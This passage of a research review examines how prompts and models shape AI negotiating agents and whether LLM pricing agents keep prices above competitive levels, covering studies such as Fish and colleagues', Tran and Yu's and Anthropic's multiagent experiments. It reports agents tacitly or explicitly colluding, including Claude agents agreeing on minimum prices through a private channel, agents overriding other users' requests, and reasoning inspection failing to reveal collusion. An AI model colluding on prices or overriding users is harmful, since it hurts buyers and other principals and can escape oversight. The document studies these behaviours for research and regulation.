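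GPT-4o-mini also negotiated poorly without help, making many losing deals in Liang and Xu's study. NegoMate's instructions may have made the model do some of what a newer reasoning model does unprompted. If so, the same prompt would help a current flagship model less. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using the collected prompts in new simulations with other technical settings. Running them on several models would show how much the ranking depends on the model.

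### Different people, different agents

The competition attracted people who wanted to write a winning prompt. Most principals will put less thought into their prompts, and they will differ in how they like to bargain. Qian and colleagues describe an experiment by Imas and colleagues (2025) in which people wrote prompts for agents that negotiated for them in a marketplace.

Imas and colleagues found that results varied more when agents negotiated than when people negotiated with each other. If agents mostly followed the habits of the underlying model, delegation should have made results more alike. Qian and colleagues take this finding to suggest that differences between people enter the negotiation through their prompts.

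It is less obvious why the differences would grow. One possibility is that people adjust as they talk. A seller who planned to hold out for a high price may soften when the buyer is about to leave, whereas an agent with that plan in its prompt may stick to it. Another is that people leave things out of their instructions, and the agent fills the gaps differently each time. If so, some of the extra variation comes from the model, not from differences in what people wanted.

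The experiment doesn't settle whether the model or the prompt matters more, because it compares agents with people, not one model with another. But it does mean a firm can't assume that using one piece of software will give it one negotiating policy. If 20 buyers in a purchasing department each write their own instructions, suppliers may get very different terms depending on who wrote the prompt.

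### Why the studies disagree

Some of the conflict is a matter of arithmetic, because the effect of a choice on an experiment's results depends on how much that choice varied. Suppose a stronger model adds $3 to a sale and a careful prompt adds $6. Half of the sellers have the stronger model, but only one in 20 writes a careful prompt. The variance that each factor adds to prices is

p × (1 − p) × d²

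where p is the share of sellers who have the better version and d is the difference it makes to the price. This gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 9 = 2.25 for the model and 0.05 × 0.95 × 36 = 1.71 for the prompt. The model explains more of the variation in prices, even though a careful prompt is worth twice as much to anyone who writes one. If half of the sellers wrote careful prompts, the figure for the prompt would rise to 9, four times the figure for the model.

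The real studies probably differ in how much their models and instructions varied. The two models in Anthropic's Project Deal were far apart in ability, while the instructions came from short interviews about cheap items. Vaccaro and colleagues offered prizes and gave people days to refine their prompts, but didn't vary the model. Low stakes may also have limited the effort people put into their instructions in Project Deal, although neither experiment tested this.

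The kind of instruction probably also matters. One participant in Project Deal asked Anthropic's Claude to haggle like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, which changes how an offer sounds but leaves the agent to decide how much to offer. "Be tough" is not much more specific. But a discount factor or a budget is a number the agent can use in a calculation. When Zhu and colleagues gave buyers the largest budgets instead of the smallest, the average discount fell by almost nine percentage points.

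This explanation is also an inference, because Liang and Xu, who varied a number, and Anthropic, which varied the tone, used different markets and models. Tone can have a substantial effect, as it did in the competition and in Herold and colleagues' experiment with human suppliers. Still, a principal with limited time would probably do better to tell the agent what each item is worth to them and when to walk away than to describe a bargaining style. The main loss in Project Swap came from missing facts of this kind, and working them out was a large part of NegoMate's preparation.

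The choice of outcome measure can also hide an effect. If a tough agent gets better terms but loses some deals, its average gain may barely change, and toughness will appear to do little in a study that reports only the average. A firm with many alternative suppliers might still want that agent, since it can turn to another supplier when a negotiation fails. Toughness could also achieve only so much in Project Swap, because an agent trying to get one enjoyable book has less to gain from hard bargaining than a seller who keeps every extra dollar.

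The biggest difficulty may be that an instruction's effect depends on the model. In the neutrally worded version of Huynh and colleagues' pool game, Claude Haiku 4.5 paid an average of 18.0 units for no benefit. Telling Haiku that only its own payoff mattered reduced this by 17.7 units, and replacing Haiku with GPT-5.6 Luna while keeping the neutral wording reduced it by 17.6. For a firm using Haiku, adding that instruction or switching models would have worked almost equally well.

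For a firm using Grok 4.20, the choice of model would matter more than the instructions. Grok paid 39.8 units. The same sentence reduced that by only 3.1, while switching to GPT-5.6 Luna reduced it by 39.4. An average across models would not describe either firm's situation. A prompt that fixes a problem in one model may do very little in another, and models may rank differently under a different prompt.

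Sometimes changing the model or the instructions isn't the best solution. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on everyday tasks in which several simulated users each had their own agent and shared a resource. The agents' problems included stalling as teams grew, overriding other users' requests and making unsupported claims about other people, and they varied considerably with the model and the task.

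The remedies varied too. When agents shared a budget, designating a leader and stating priorities clearly improved the results. For group food orders, Paliskara and colleagues blocked agents from placing an order until they had read their messages, which rescued more failed orders than running them again. Unlike an instruction to read the messages first, the block didn't depend on the agent following it.

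## Do AI pricing agents keep prices above the competitive level?

An agent that posts prices doesn't haggle, so its principal can't judge it by how well it splits a surplus. Its earnings depend mostly on what rival sellers charge. When the rivals use agents too, all the sellers can end up charging more than they would under ordinary competition, which raises their profits at the buyers' expense.

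### The competitive price and the monopoly price

Suppose two shops sell the same kettle, each pays 20 for it, and every buyer chooses the cheaper one. If both charge the same price above 20, either can take all the customers by charging a penny less. The only price that neither would want to change is 20, where neither makes a profit. Economists call this Bertrand competition.

Most rival products differ a little, so a seller that raises its price loses some customers but not all. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) used a market of this kind, and several later experiments with language models have copied it. Two sellers each have a cost of 1 per unit. Customers buy one of the two products or nothing, and sales shift smoothly towards the cheaper product as the price gap grows.

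The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of a single period, and the monopoly price is what a single owner of both firms would charge. A supracompetitive price is any price above the competitive one. The table assumes 100 potential customers per period.

| | Competitive | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.47 | 1.92 |
| Units sold by each seller | 47.1 | 36.5 |
| Profit of each seller | 22.3 | 33.8 |

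To compare results across experiments, researchers use a profit index:

(profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 when sellers earn the competitive profit, 1 when they earn the monopoly profit, and negative when they earn less than the competitive profit. In this market, the monopoly profit is 11.5 higher than the competitive profit. A seller with a profit of 28.0 earns 5.7 more than the competitive profit, so its index is 5.7 / 11.5, or about 0.5.

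### When high prices can last

If both sellers charge the monopoly price of 1.92 and one drops its price to about 1.66 for a single period, that seller earns 41.2 instead of 33.8, while the other earns 20.0. Both would therefore cut their prices in a one-period market, but in a repeated market a seller also has to consider what its rival will do next.

The calculation is simplest for identical goods. Let M be the total monopoly profit per period and d the discount factor for a delay of one period. If two sellers share M forever, each gets

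M/2 + d × M/2 + d² × M/2 + … = (M/2) / (1 − d)

A seller that undercuts by a penny takes the whole market and earns almost M, but only once. Suppose its rival responds by selling at cost from then on, so that neither makes any further profit. Keeping the high price is at least as good as undercutting if

(M/2) / (1 − d) ≥ M, which simplifies to d ≥ 1/2.

The high price is harder to sustain with more sellers. With n sellers, each gets only M/n by keeping the high price, so the condition becomes d ≥ 1 − 1/n. The threshold is two thirds for three sellers and three quarters for four. In Calvano and colleagues' market, where a price cut wins only some of the rival's customers, the threshold for two sellers is about 0.4.

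Online shops can change prices every day or faster, and a profit is worth almost as much a day later, so real sellers can easily meet the condition. But meeting it only means that high prices can last, not that they will, because charging the competitive price in every period is also an equilibrium, whatever the discount factor. The threat of a price war also works only if rivals notice a price cut and respond.

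Economists count that response as part of collusion, in which sellers reward each other for high prices and punish price cuts. Collusion is tacit when sellers do this without an agreement. High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a seller may have failed to discover that a lower price would earn more.

### Programs that learned by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues' sellers were not language models. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of estimates of what each price will earn in the long run, given the prices both sellers charged in the previous period. After each period, the program updates the estimate for the price it has just tried:

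new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × (profit + d × best estimate for the next period)

The learning rate a determines how much weight the latest experience gets. Each seller had 15 possible prices, so its table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The programs started by choosing prices at random and experimented less and less over time.

The pricing agents couldn't communicate and knew nothing about the market at the start. They still reached an average profit index of 0.70 to 0.90, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented. With one typical combination of these settings, the index was 0.85 for two sellers, 0.64 for three and 0.56 for four.

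To find out why prices stayed high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for one period. The other program then cut its price too, and prices usually climbed back within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first program's discounted profits in more than 95% of cases, by 3% to 4% on average. When the programs had no record of past prices, or were set to maximize only current profit, their profits stayed fairly close to the competitive level.

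The main objections concern whether real firms would ever reach collusive prices. With mid-range settings, learning took an average of 850,000 periods, which is about a year and a half if prices change every minute, or more than 2,300 years if they change daily. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, June 2026) concluded that Q-learning takes too long to reach collusion for it to matter to a firm.

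They also object to the symmetry of the experiments. Both firms use the same algorithm, start at the same moment with the same settings, and keep using it even though the first alternative pricing rule performs better. In their view, real firms would need something like an explicit cartel agreement to synchronise so closely. In *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Simple Rule-Based Pricing*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) similarly found that a seller facing a learning program often earns more with a simple rule than with a learning program of its own.

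Another objection is that the programs may have explored too little. A program that stops experimenting before it has properly tested a price cut may keep charging a high price without having learned to punish anyone. *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of algorithms that operate batteries, showed that apparent collusion could come from too little exploration instead of sophisticated strategy. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025) derived conditions under which Q-learning programs lock in high prices once experimentation ends. The programs did punish the forced price cuts, which partly answers this objection but not the ones about speed and symmetry.

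Language models largely remove the problem of slow learning. Their training text covers prices, competitors and price wars, so they don't need hundreds of thousands of periods to learn that a price cut might start a price war.

### Language models in the same market

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024; latest version August 2026) puts language models into Calvano and colleagues' market. The study used GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that found the best price when it had no rival. Two GPT-4 agents then set prices for 300 periods. Each saw its cost, the last 100 periods of both sellers' prices, and its own sales and profits. It could also leave itself notes on its plans and insights. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

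Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the agents' instructions, running 21 markets with each. Both versions made long-run profit the top priority. The profit wording also told agents to avoid "actions which undermine profitability". The undercutting wording encouraged risky experiments and reminded agents that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales.

Agents charged prices above the competitive level with both versions. In the last 50 periods, agents with the undercutting wording charged an average of 1.69 and earned 28.6 each, a profit index of about 0.55. Agents with the profit wording charged much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and earned close to monopoly profits. Neither version mentioned collusion or included an instruction to cooperate.

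Fish and colleagues asked new agents with each wording whether a lower price than the competitor's would typically sell more. Both kinds answered yes 20 times out of 20, so the undercutting wording didn't give the agents new information. It seems to have changed how they used what they already knew.

Fish and colleagues also added to the undercutting wording that earlier profit is always better than later profit. The average price stayed at 1.69, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often. Preferring earlier profit might weaken the threat of a future price war, but the theory doesn't clearly predict a fall in prices, because that preference is consistent with any discount factor below 1, including 0.99.

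In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test of the profit wording with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, but the average profit was 27.2, a profit index of only 0.43. Two sellers that always charged 1.79 would earn about 32.5 each. Prices must therefore have varied a lot between sellers, periods or runs, and some of the high prices were bad for the firms as well as for buyers.

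*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found that the prompt's wording had the same effect, but prices were lower. With the profit wording, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the undercutting wording, the average price was below the competitive level. A firm or regulator therefore can't assume that the same prompt will produce prices above the competitive level with every model.

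Other research teams have found the same general result. *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* found above-competitive prices between two sellers run by language models, with prompts in English and Portuguese. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models in Calvano and colleagues' market. All three proprietary models kept profits above the competitive level even in markets with three sellers, where collusion should be harder.

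### Do agents avoid price wars?

GPT-4 wrote down its plans, so Fish and colleagues could search them for a reason behind the high prices. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the plans mentioned a price war. By an automated measure of meaning, 221 of those were closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one. Agents with the profit wording wrote about 60% of those 221 sentences.

Fish and colleagues tested whether an agent's written plan influences the price it sets. They returned a simulation to an earlier period, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent set its price again. In 3,024 such trials, the agents charged 0.039 more on average than they originally had. A sentence about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038.

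Both changes also erased the agent's notes on its insights, which might have affected the price. But losing the notes can't explain why the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions, so the written plans clearly influenced pricing. The effect of one sentence was less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

Fish and colleagues also checked whether agents followed each other's prices. With the profit wording, a 10-cent cut by one seller predicted a cut of about 1 cent by the other in the next period. With the undercutting wording, the predicted cut was about a fifth of a cent. Fish and colleagues interpret this as consistent with rewards and punishments.

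This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the planted sentences. A seller that maximizes only its current profit will also lower its price when a rival does, because its old price is no longer the most profitable. Prices can therefore move together in a competitive market. To distinguish punishment from this ordinary reaction, an experiment has to force one seller to cut its price and measure how strongly the rival responds.

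### Would anyone punish a price cut?

In October 2026, Tran and Yu ran that test on language models in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* They copied a running market and forced one agent in the copy to cut its price for one period, usually by 10%. The original market continued without the cut. Both markets used the same random settings where the software allowed it, so a later difference between them in the rival's price came mostly from the cut.

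Suppose two agents both charge 1.81 and one cuts to 1.63. If the other punishes cuts, it might drop to 1.63 or lower in the next period. A cautious agent would avoid cutting its own price because the other might retaliate, but it would not retaliate itself. An agent that follows a fixed rule, such as charging twice its cost, would stay at 1.81. Any of these agents could charge 1.81 for years if neither side cut first.

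A rival can profit by undercutting agents that price high out of caution or habit, so one aggressive seller could take much of their business. Agents that punish undercutting can keep each other's prices high.

In this market, when a rival cuts its price, a seller that maximises only its current profit cuts its own price by about 29% to 44% as much. Tran and Yu counted a response as punishment only if it was clearly larger than that. The table shows agents facing copies of themselves. The small model is Qwen3-0.6B, which Tran and Yu trained with rewards for profit. Its figures come from one training run of each kind.

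| Agent | Profit index | Response per unit of the cut | Did cutting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning program | 0.86 | 1.30 | No |
| Small model trained against its own copies | 0.10 | 0.00 | Unclear |
| Small model trained against a rival that copied its last price | 0.96 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Small model trained against a rival that often undercut | 0.96 | 1.00 | No |
| gpt-oss-20b, prompted only | 0.18 | 0.23 | Unclear |
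| GPT-5.2, prompted only | 0.27 | 1.01 | Unclear |

The trained models in the third and fourth rows both charged about twice their cost and earned almost the monopoly profit, so their prices and profits could not reveal that they responded differently to price cuts. The model trained against a price-copying rival never cut its price, because it had learned that cuts reduced its later profits, but it also did not respond to cuts by others. The model trained against an undercutting rival had learned to match cuts in full.

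Matching the rival's price cuts made a 10% cut unprofitable in only four of nine training runs, and cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. A sustained price war would have deterred the rival, but none of the models discovered this response on its own. They almost never tried it, so training had little to reinforce.

Among nine models that Tran and Yu prompted to set prices without further training, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut almost exactly, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. Many of the other models seemed to set prices by habit. Multiplying the currency unit by ten, which doesn't change the best strategy, shifted relative prices in six of Tran and Yu's seven tests. Changing the units had a similar effect in Han and colleagues' prisoner's dilemmas.

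Tran and Yu also showed that price correlations can be misleading evidence of punishment. They tested a gpt-oss-20b agent whose goal covered only the current period, so it had no reason to punish. Its price still moved by 0.21 units for each one-unit difference in its rival's past price, about twice the figure Fish and colleagues found for GPT-4 with the profit wording.

These results don't rule out punishment by GPT-4, which Tran and Yu did not test. Their sessions with GPT-5.2 lasted only 100 periods, against 300 in Fish and colleagues' experiment, and prices were still falling at the end of two sessions. A test with a single one-period cut could also miss an agent that punishes only repeated undercutting. Still, high prices between language models are now hard to accept as proof of collusion without a test that forces one agent to cut its price.

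Reading the models' reasoning is not a good substitute for this test. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and did retaliate, but open models mentioned them in up to 16% of theirs and did not retaliate. Lee and Park found that, with three sellers, GPT-5's reasoning accurately reflected which rivals influenced its prices, yet its profits remained above the competitive level, so an overseer who looked only for deceptive reasoning would have found little to report.

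When firms buy the same AI model, a shared bias towards high prices could be enough to keep prices high. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses two sellers that take price recommendations from one pre-trained model with such a bias. If the model's output follows the bias only loosely, prices become competitive in the long run. Above a critical level of consistency, the market can settle on either competitive or collusive prices. Firms usually want consistent output, so ordinary efforts to make the software reliable could increase the risk of collusive prices. This result comes from a mathematical model, and nobody has measured the critical level for a commercial product.

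### Claude agents in one market

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) also attributes the results of a set of experiments to similarity between agents. Three to eight Claude agents sold in a Bertrand pricing game. Each paid the same wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit.

When the agents had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide up the market. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. The collusion was clear from their messages, so identifying it does not require a subtle test of intentions.

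Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents could still see each other's prices on a public listings board, and they matched those prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices are weaker evidence because fierce competition between identical sellers also leads to identical prices, as it did with the two kettle shops. To tell collusion from competition, we would need to know how far above 10 the matched prices were, and Anthropic's account doesn't give that figure.

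Similarity between agents can also break cooperation. When Anthropic had Claude agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and let them communicate, they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Identical pricing agents might therefore keep prices high for a while and then suddenly start a price war.

### Agreements, profits and harm to buyers

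The agreement on minimum prices and the silent price matching may cost buyers the same amount, but competition law mostly targets agreements. If a firm's agent keeps prices high without contacting anyone, there may be no agreement for an authority to find. The firm may also not know that its agent is doing this. In an experiment by Fish and colleagues, agents running on GPT-4 reached near-monopoly profits, but when the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, it said it would not.

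Raising prices above the competitive level harms buyers more than it benefits sellers. In Calvano and colleagues' market, which has 100 potential customers, moving from the competitive to the monopoly price raises the two sellers' combined profit by about 23 per period. Buyers lose about 39, by the standard formula for this type of demand. At the monopoly price, 73 customers still buy but pay 31% more, and another 21 who would have bought at the competitive price no longer do. The difference of 16 between the buyers' loss and the sellers' gain goes to no one.

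Prices can be high enough to hurt sellers as well as buyers. Before training, Tran and Yu's small model charged so far above the monopoly price that it earned only 13% of the competitive profit. Its profit index was −1.69, which someone looking only at profits might mistake for a sign of ruinous price cutting. An audit meant to protect buyers therefore has to check prices as well as the profit index.

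A high price benefits the principal only if rivals also price high. When Fish and colleagues had agents with the two different wordings compete, both charged prices above the competitive level, but the agent with the undercutting wording charged less and earned more.

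## Which settings and rivals make high prices last or collapse?

Fish and colleagues found that two wordings of a prompt led to different prices. Prices can also depend on other deployment settings, such as the data an agent sees, how often it acts and the form of its output. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) varied these settings with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The same model kept prices high in one setup and competed them down almost to cost in another.

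Their main market works like the one with the two kettle shops, except that buyers split equally if prices match. Each unit costs 0.10, and buyers want 1,000 units per period at any price up to 0.36. Most sellers choose from 21 prices, 0.013 apart. If both charge two steps above cost, each earns 0.026 per unit on 500 units. Undercutting by one step would earn a seller 0.013 per unit on 1,000 units, which is the same total, so neither gains by it. At three steps above cost, a seller does gain by undercutting. The competitive range is therefore 0.100 to 0.126.

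### What the agent sees

The first type of agent set a new price every period. It saw the last 100 periods in full, including its rival's prices, and its prompt used Fish and colleagues' wording about profit. When two copies competed, buyers kept only 15% of the surplus, which implies an average price of about 0.32.

The second type made a decision only every 25 or 50 periods. It saw a summary of sales and earnings at each of its own prices, but not its rival's prices. It gave each of the 21 prices a probability, and software used those probabilities to draw prices at random until the next decision. When two copies competed, prices fell quickly and buyers kept 95% of the surplus, which implies an average price of about 0.11. The prompt's wording can't explain the difference, because the version that acted every 50 periods also had the profit wording.

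Bichler and colleagues changed settings separately in Calvano and colleagues' market to find out which ones mattered. They scored prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Asking the agents for a spread of prices instead of a single price left them at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices and replacing the full history with a summary each roughly halved the score. Doing both lowered it further, and the complete second setup scored 0.13. Each figure comes from five runs that varied widely, so the order of these effects is more reliable than their size.

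The agents' notes also differed. When agents saw full histories and rival prices, 96% to 99% of notes discussed the rival, for example how to avoid a price war. When they saw summaries and rival prices were hidden, only 3% to 6% of notes discussed the rival, and agents wrote mostly about which of their own prices had worked.

A simple program could imitate the second type of agent. It keeps most of its previous spread, favours prices that recently earned money, and tends to avoid prices above its current one. When Bichler and colleagues put this program in the agent's place, its final prices were on average within 0.020 of the agent's, closer than any other program they tried. The low prices therefore don't require any reasoning about competition. If an agent is slow to try higher prices and can't see whether its rival would follow, its prices tend to drift down.

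### One agent holds the price and another undercuts it

Bichler and colleagues also paired the first type of agent with one that chose a spread of prices from a summary, but did so every period. When both could see each other's prices, they reached the top of the price range after about 45 periods. In the last 100 periods, the first agent always charged the maximum of 0.36. The second matched that price two thirds of the time and otherwise charged one step less, which won it every buyer. It therefore earned about two thirds of the total profit, since it got half when prices matched and all of it when it undercut. Together they earned 98% of the monopoly profit.

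When the second agent couldn't see its rival's prices, both agents' prices moved in cycles. The first agent raised its price, the second raised its own but stayed lower, and the first occasionally undercut it to win back buyers before raising its price again. Prices averaged 0.26, and the second agent took 71% of the profit. Hiding prices had made two copies compete harder, but here the second agent could tell from its own sales that high prices were still profitable.

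Each of these mixed markets ran only once, for 300 periods, so the exact profit shares mean little. Which seller earns more can also change. In another pairing, both agents set single prices and saw each other's, but one had the full history and the other a summary. With Gemini, the agent with the summary took 86% of the profit. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra at medium reasoning effort, the agent with the full history took 96%. With reasoning turned off, both charged almost the maximum and split the profit equally. Prices were well above the competitive range in all three runs, which differed mainly in how the sellers split the profit.

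### Agents against ordinary pricing programs

A seller has a reason to switch to a language model only if it earns more than ordinary pricing software. Bichler and colleagues ran the agent that acted every 25 periods against four ordinary learning programs, ten times each, for 2,000 periods. It took 71% to 72% of the total profit on average by undercutting the programs, which it did in 57% to 60% of the last 200 periods. Buyers kept 72% to 84% of the surplus, so an agent can be profitable for the seller using it without keeping prices close to the maximum.

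The agent had an advantage because the programs were still exploring. When programs that learn only from their own profits compete with each other, they typically take 100,000 to 10 million periods to settle near the competitive price. The agent's lead might disappear in the long run, but for a shop that changes prices daily, 2,000 periods is more than five years.

Programs learn much faster when they use the rival's price to calculate what every possible price would have earned. One such program kept its price one or two steps below a single-price agent's and took 71% of the profit over 300 periods. After about 200 periods, the single-price agent dropped its high price and both fell to about 0.19.

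A very simple program had the opposite effect. It raised its price by one step after any period with a sale and lowered it after a period without one. From the third period on, the agent charged the same price as the program, so both made sales and the program kept raising its price. Both reached the maximum price in period 21 and stayed there. An agent can therefore end up charging high prices alongside a program that has no strategy.

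### Differences in patience and data

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, started from the theory of when high prices can last. Let G be the extra profit from one period of undercutting, L the profit lost in each later period if a price war follows, and r the chance that the rival detects the cut. Keeping the high price is at least as good as undercutting if the discount factor d satisfies

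d ≥ G / (G + r × L)

At the monopoly price in Calvano and colleagues' market, G is 7.4 and L is 11.5, so the threshold is about 0.39 if the rival always detects a cut. If the rival detects only one cut in ten, the threshold rises to about 0.87. Both sellers must meet the condition, so in theory one impatient seller is enough to prevent lasting collusion.

Keppo and colleagues tested these predictions in the same market, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. Prompts gave patient agents a discount factor of 0.95 and impatient agents a discount factor of 0. The table shows average prices for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 (ten runs per condition) and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini (five runs per condition).

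| Sellers | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 2.31 |
| Both impatient | 1.47 | 1.05 |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| Both patient, but only one sees its rival's prices | 1.58 | 2.09 |

Two patient DeepSeek-R1 agents charged 22% more than the competitive price. This markup fell to 10% when the agents differed in patience, to 7% when they had unequal access to prices, and to between 2% and 8% when a Q-learning program replaced one of them. It was still 21% when the 32-billion-parameter model was paired with a 14-billion-parameter one.

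The same differences lowered GPT-5-mini's prices, but the prices stayed above the monopoly price, so "fragility" describes these results poorly. The sellers probably benefited from the lower prices. Each earns about 33 if both charge 2.00, but only about 24 if both charge 2.31, because the higher price drives away so many customers.

The results also give little evidence about how long high prices last, because Keppo and colleagues stopped a run once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods. Two patient DeepSeek agents met this condition after about 195 periods.

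Adding sellers lowered prices, but they stayed further above the competitive level than reported. Markets of three, four and five patient DeepSeek agents had prices of 2.00, 1.63 and 1.51. Keppo and colleagues report these as 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive price, but they use the competitive price for two sellers, 1.47, in every case. The same demand formula gives competitive prices of 1.37 for three sellers, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five, so the agents' prices were about 46%, 23% and 15% above the competitive level. The three-seller price equals the monopoly price for that market.

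### Which model raises the price, and which one profits?

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) put four sellers in this kind of market. It used the cheapest models from four developers (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek Flash), with reasoning set as low as possible. Lee ran 11 combinations of these models 20 times each, with each run lasting 200 periods. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The table shows averages over the last 50 periods for eight of the combinations.

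| Sellers | Price | Profit index |
|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 |

Much of this pattern comes from the models' opening prices and when they stop adjusting them. Gemini always started at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which both models rarely changed theirs. Markets with two Gemini sellers started higher and usually settled higher. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices settled at 3.00, the opening price, and each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

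The GPT sellers followed each other's prices without settling, and in 14 of 20 runs their prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2. Two GPT sellers were enough to make a market's prices unstable. Only 11 of 100 runs with GPT sellers reached a stable price, compared with 102 of 120 runs without them.

Gemini raised prices but gained less from this than its rivals. When it shared a market with DeepSeek, it charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged 1.79. That six-cent gap gave DeepSeek a profit index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini. After the first 30 periods, Gemini responded to only 22% of new undercuts by cutting its own price, so DeepSeek could keep its lower price without starting a price war. Bichler and colleagues found the same pattern in their mixed markets, but from one run rather than the 20 here.

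Mixing models doesn't reliably lower prices. Across all combinations, the average profit index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in same-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market with one of each model was the clearest exception.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy is to tell the agents not to collude. When Keppo and colleagues gave two patient GPT-5-mini agents this instruction, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above the cost of 1. At that price each seller earns about a tenth of the competitive profit, so few firms would add the instruction voluntarily. A regulator would also struggle to check that it was still in the prompt.

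Garra compared three remedies using DeepSeek-V3.1 and Fish and colleagues' profit wording, with seven runs of each.

| Remedy | Average price | Competitive price | Runs above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.47 | 7 |
| Warning in the prompt that the market is monitored | 1.58 | 1.47 | 6 |
| Penalty taken from profits | 1.51 | 1.47 | 3 |
| Extra seller with random prices | 1.33 | 1.38 | 0 |

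The penalty is modeled on damages in a cartel case. The simulated regulator keeps a running total of each seller's overcharges, multiplies it by a chance of detection that rises with the market price, and subtracts the result from the seller's profit. Garra did not tell the agents about the rule, so they saw only that high prices earned less than before. The formula would be hard to apply in a real market because it requires the competitive price, which regulators rarely know outside a simulation.

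The extra seller lowered prices most, even though its own prices were centred on 1.47, the competitive price before it entered. But it also took customers, so part of the effect is ordinary competition from a third firm. Regulators can encourage firms to enter a real market, but adding a seller there is usually harder than adding one to a simulation.

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested published rules with penalties in a different kind of market. Two firms sell the same two products and choose how much of each to make, and a product's price falls as its total output rises. The firms can collude by dividing the market, with each making mostly one product. Software checked for signs of this and responded with a warning, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. Firms could return to good standing by changing their behaviour.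 Each agent's prompt listed its current status and the possible penalties.

Without rules, 50% of the 90 runs ended in severe collusion. A written prohibition with no penalties reduced this only to 44.4%, while the enforced rules reduced it to 5.6%. The improvement appeared in all six pairings of models, three of which combined models from different developers. Without rules, those mixed pairings colluded about as much as the others.

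However, the software looked for concentrated and specialised production, the same signs Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used to measure collusion. The agents may have learned to avoid this pattern, which brought fines, without competing much harder. Total profits fell by 16%, but the fines may account for part of that. The rules also needed constant enforcement, with 427 fines over the 90 runs.

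The evidence on instructions conflicts even for a single model. Keppo and colleagues eliminated GPT-5-mini's high prices with an instruction, but the written prohibition made the same model collude more in the quantity-setting market, raising its average score from 2.93 to 3.60, where 4 is severe. The wording and the market both differed, so it isn't clear which was responsible. A regulator can't assume that a prohibition that works in one market will work in another.

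Bichler and colleagues suggest that platforms could also give pricing agents delayed or summarised information instead of rivals' full price histories. In their tests, this roughly halved the price rise between copies of the same agent. But in one mixed market where one agent couldn't see its rival's prices, prices still averaged 0.26, against a cost of 0.10.

### What can a test of one model against itself show?

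Lee's results show how such a test compares with what happens against other models. In the table, two of the four sellers use the row's model and the other two use the column's model. Each figure is the row model's profit index.

| | Gemini | Claude | DeepSeek | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Claude | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
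| GPT | 0.17 | −0.32 | −0.48 | −0.15 |

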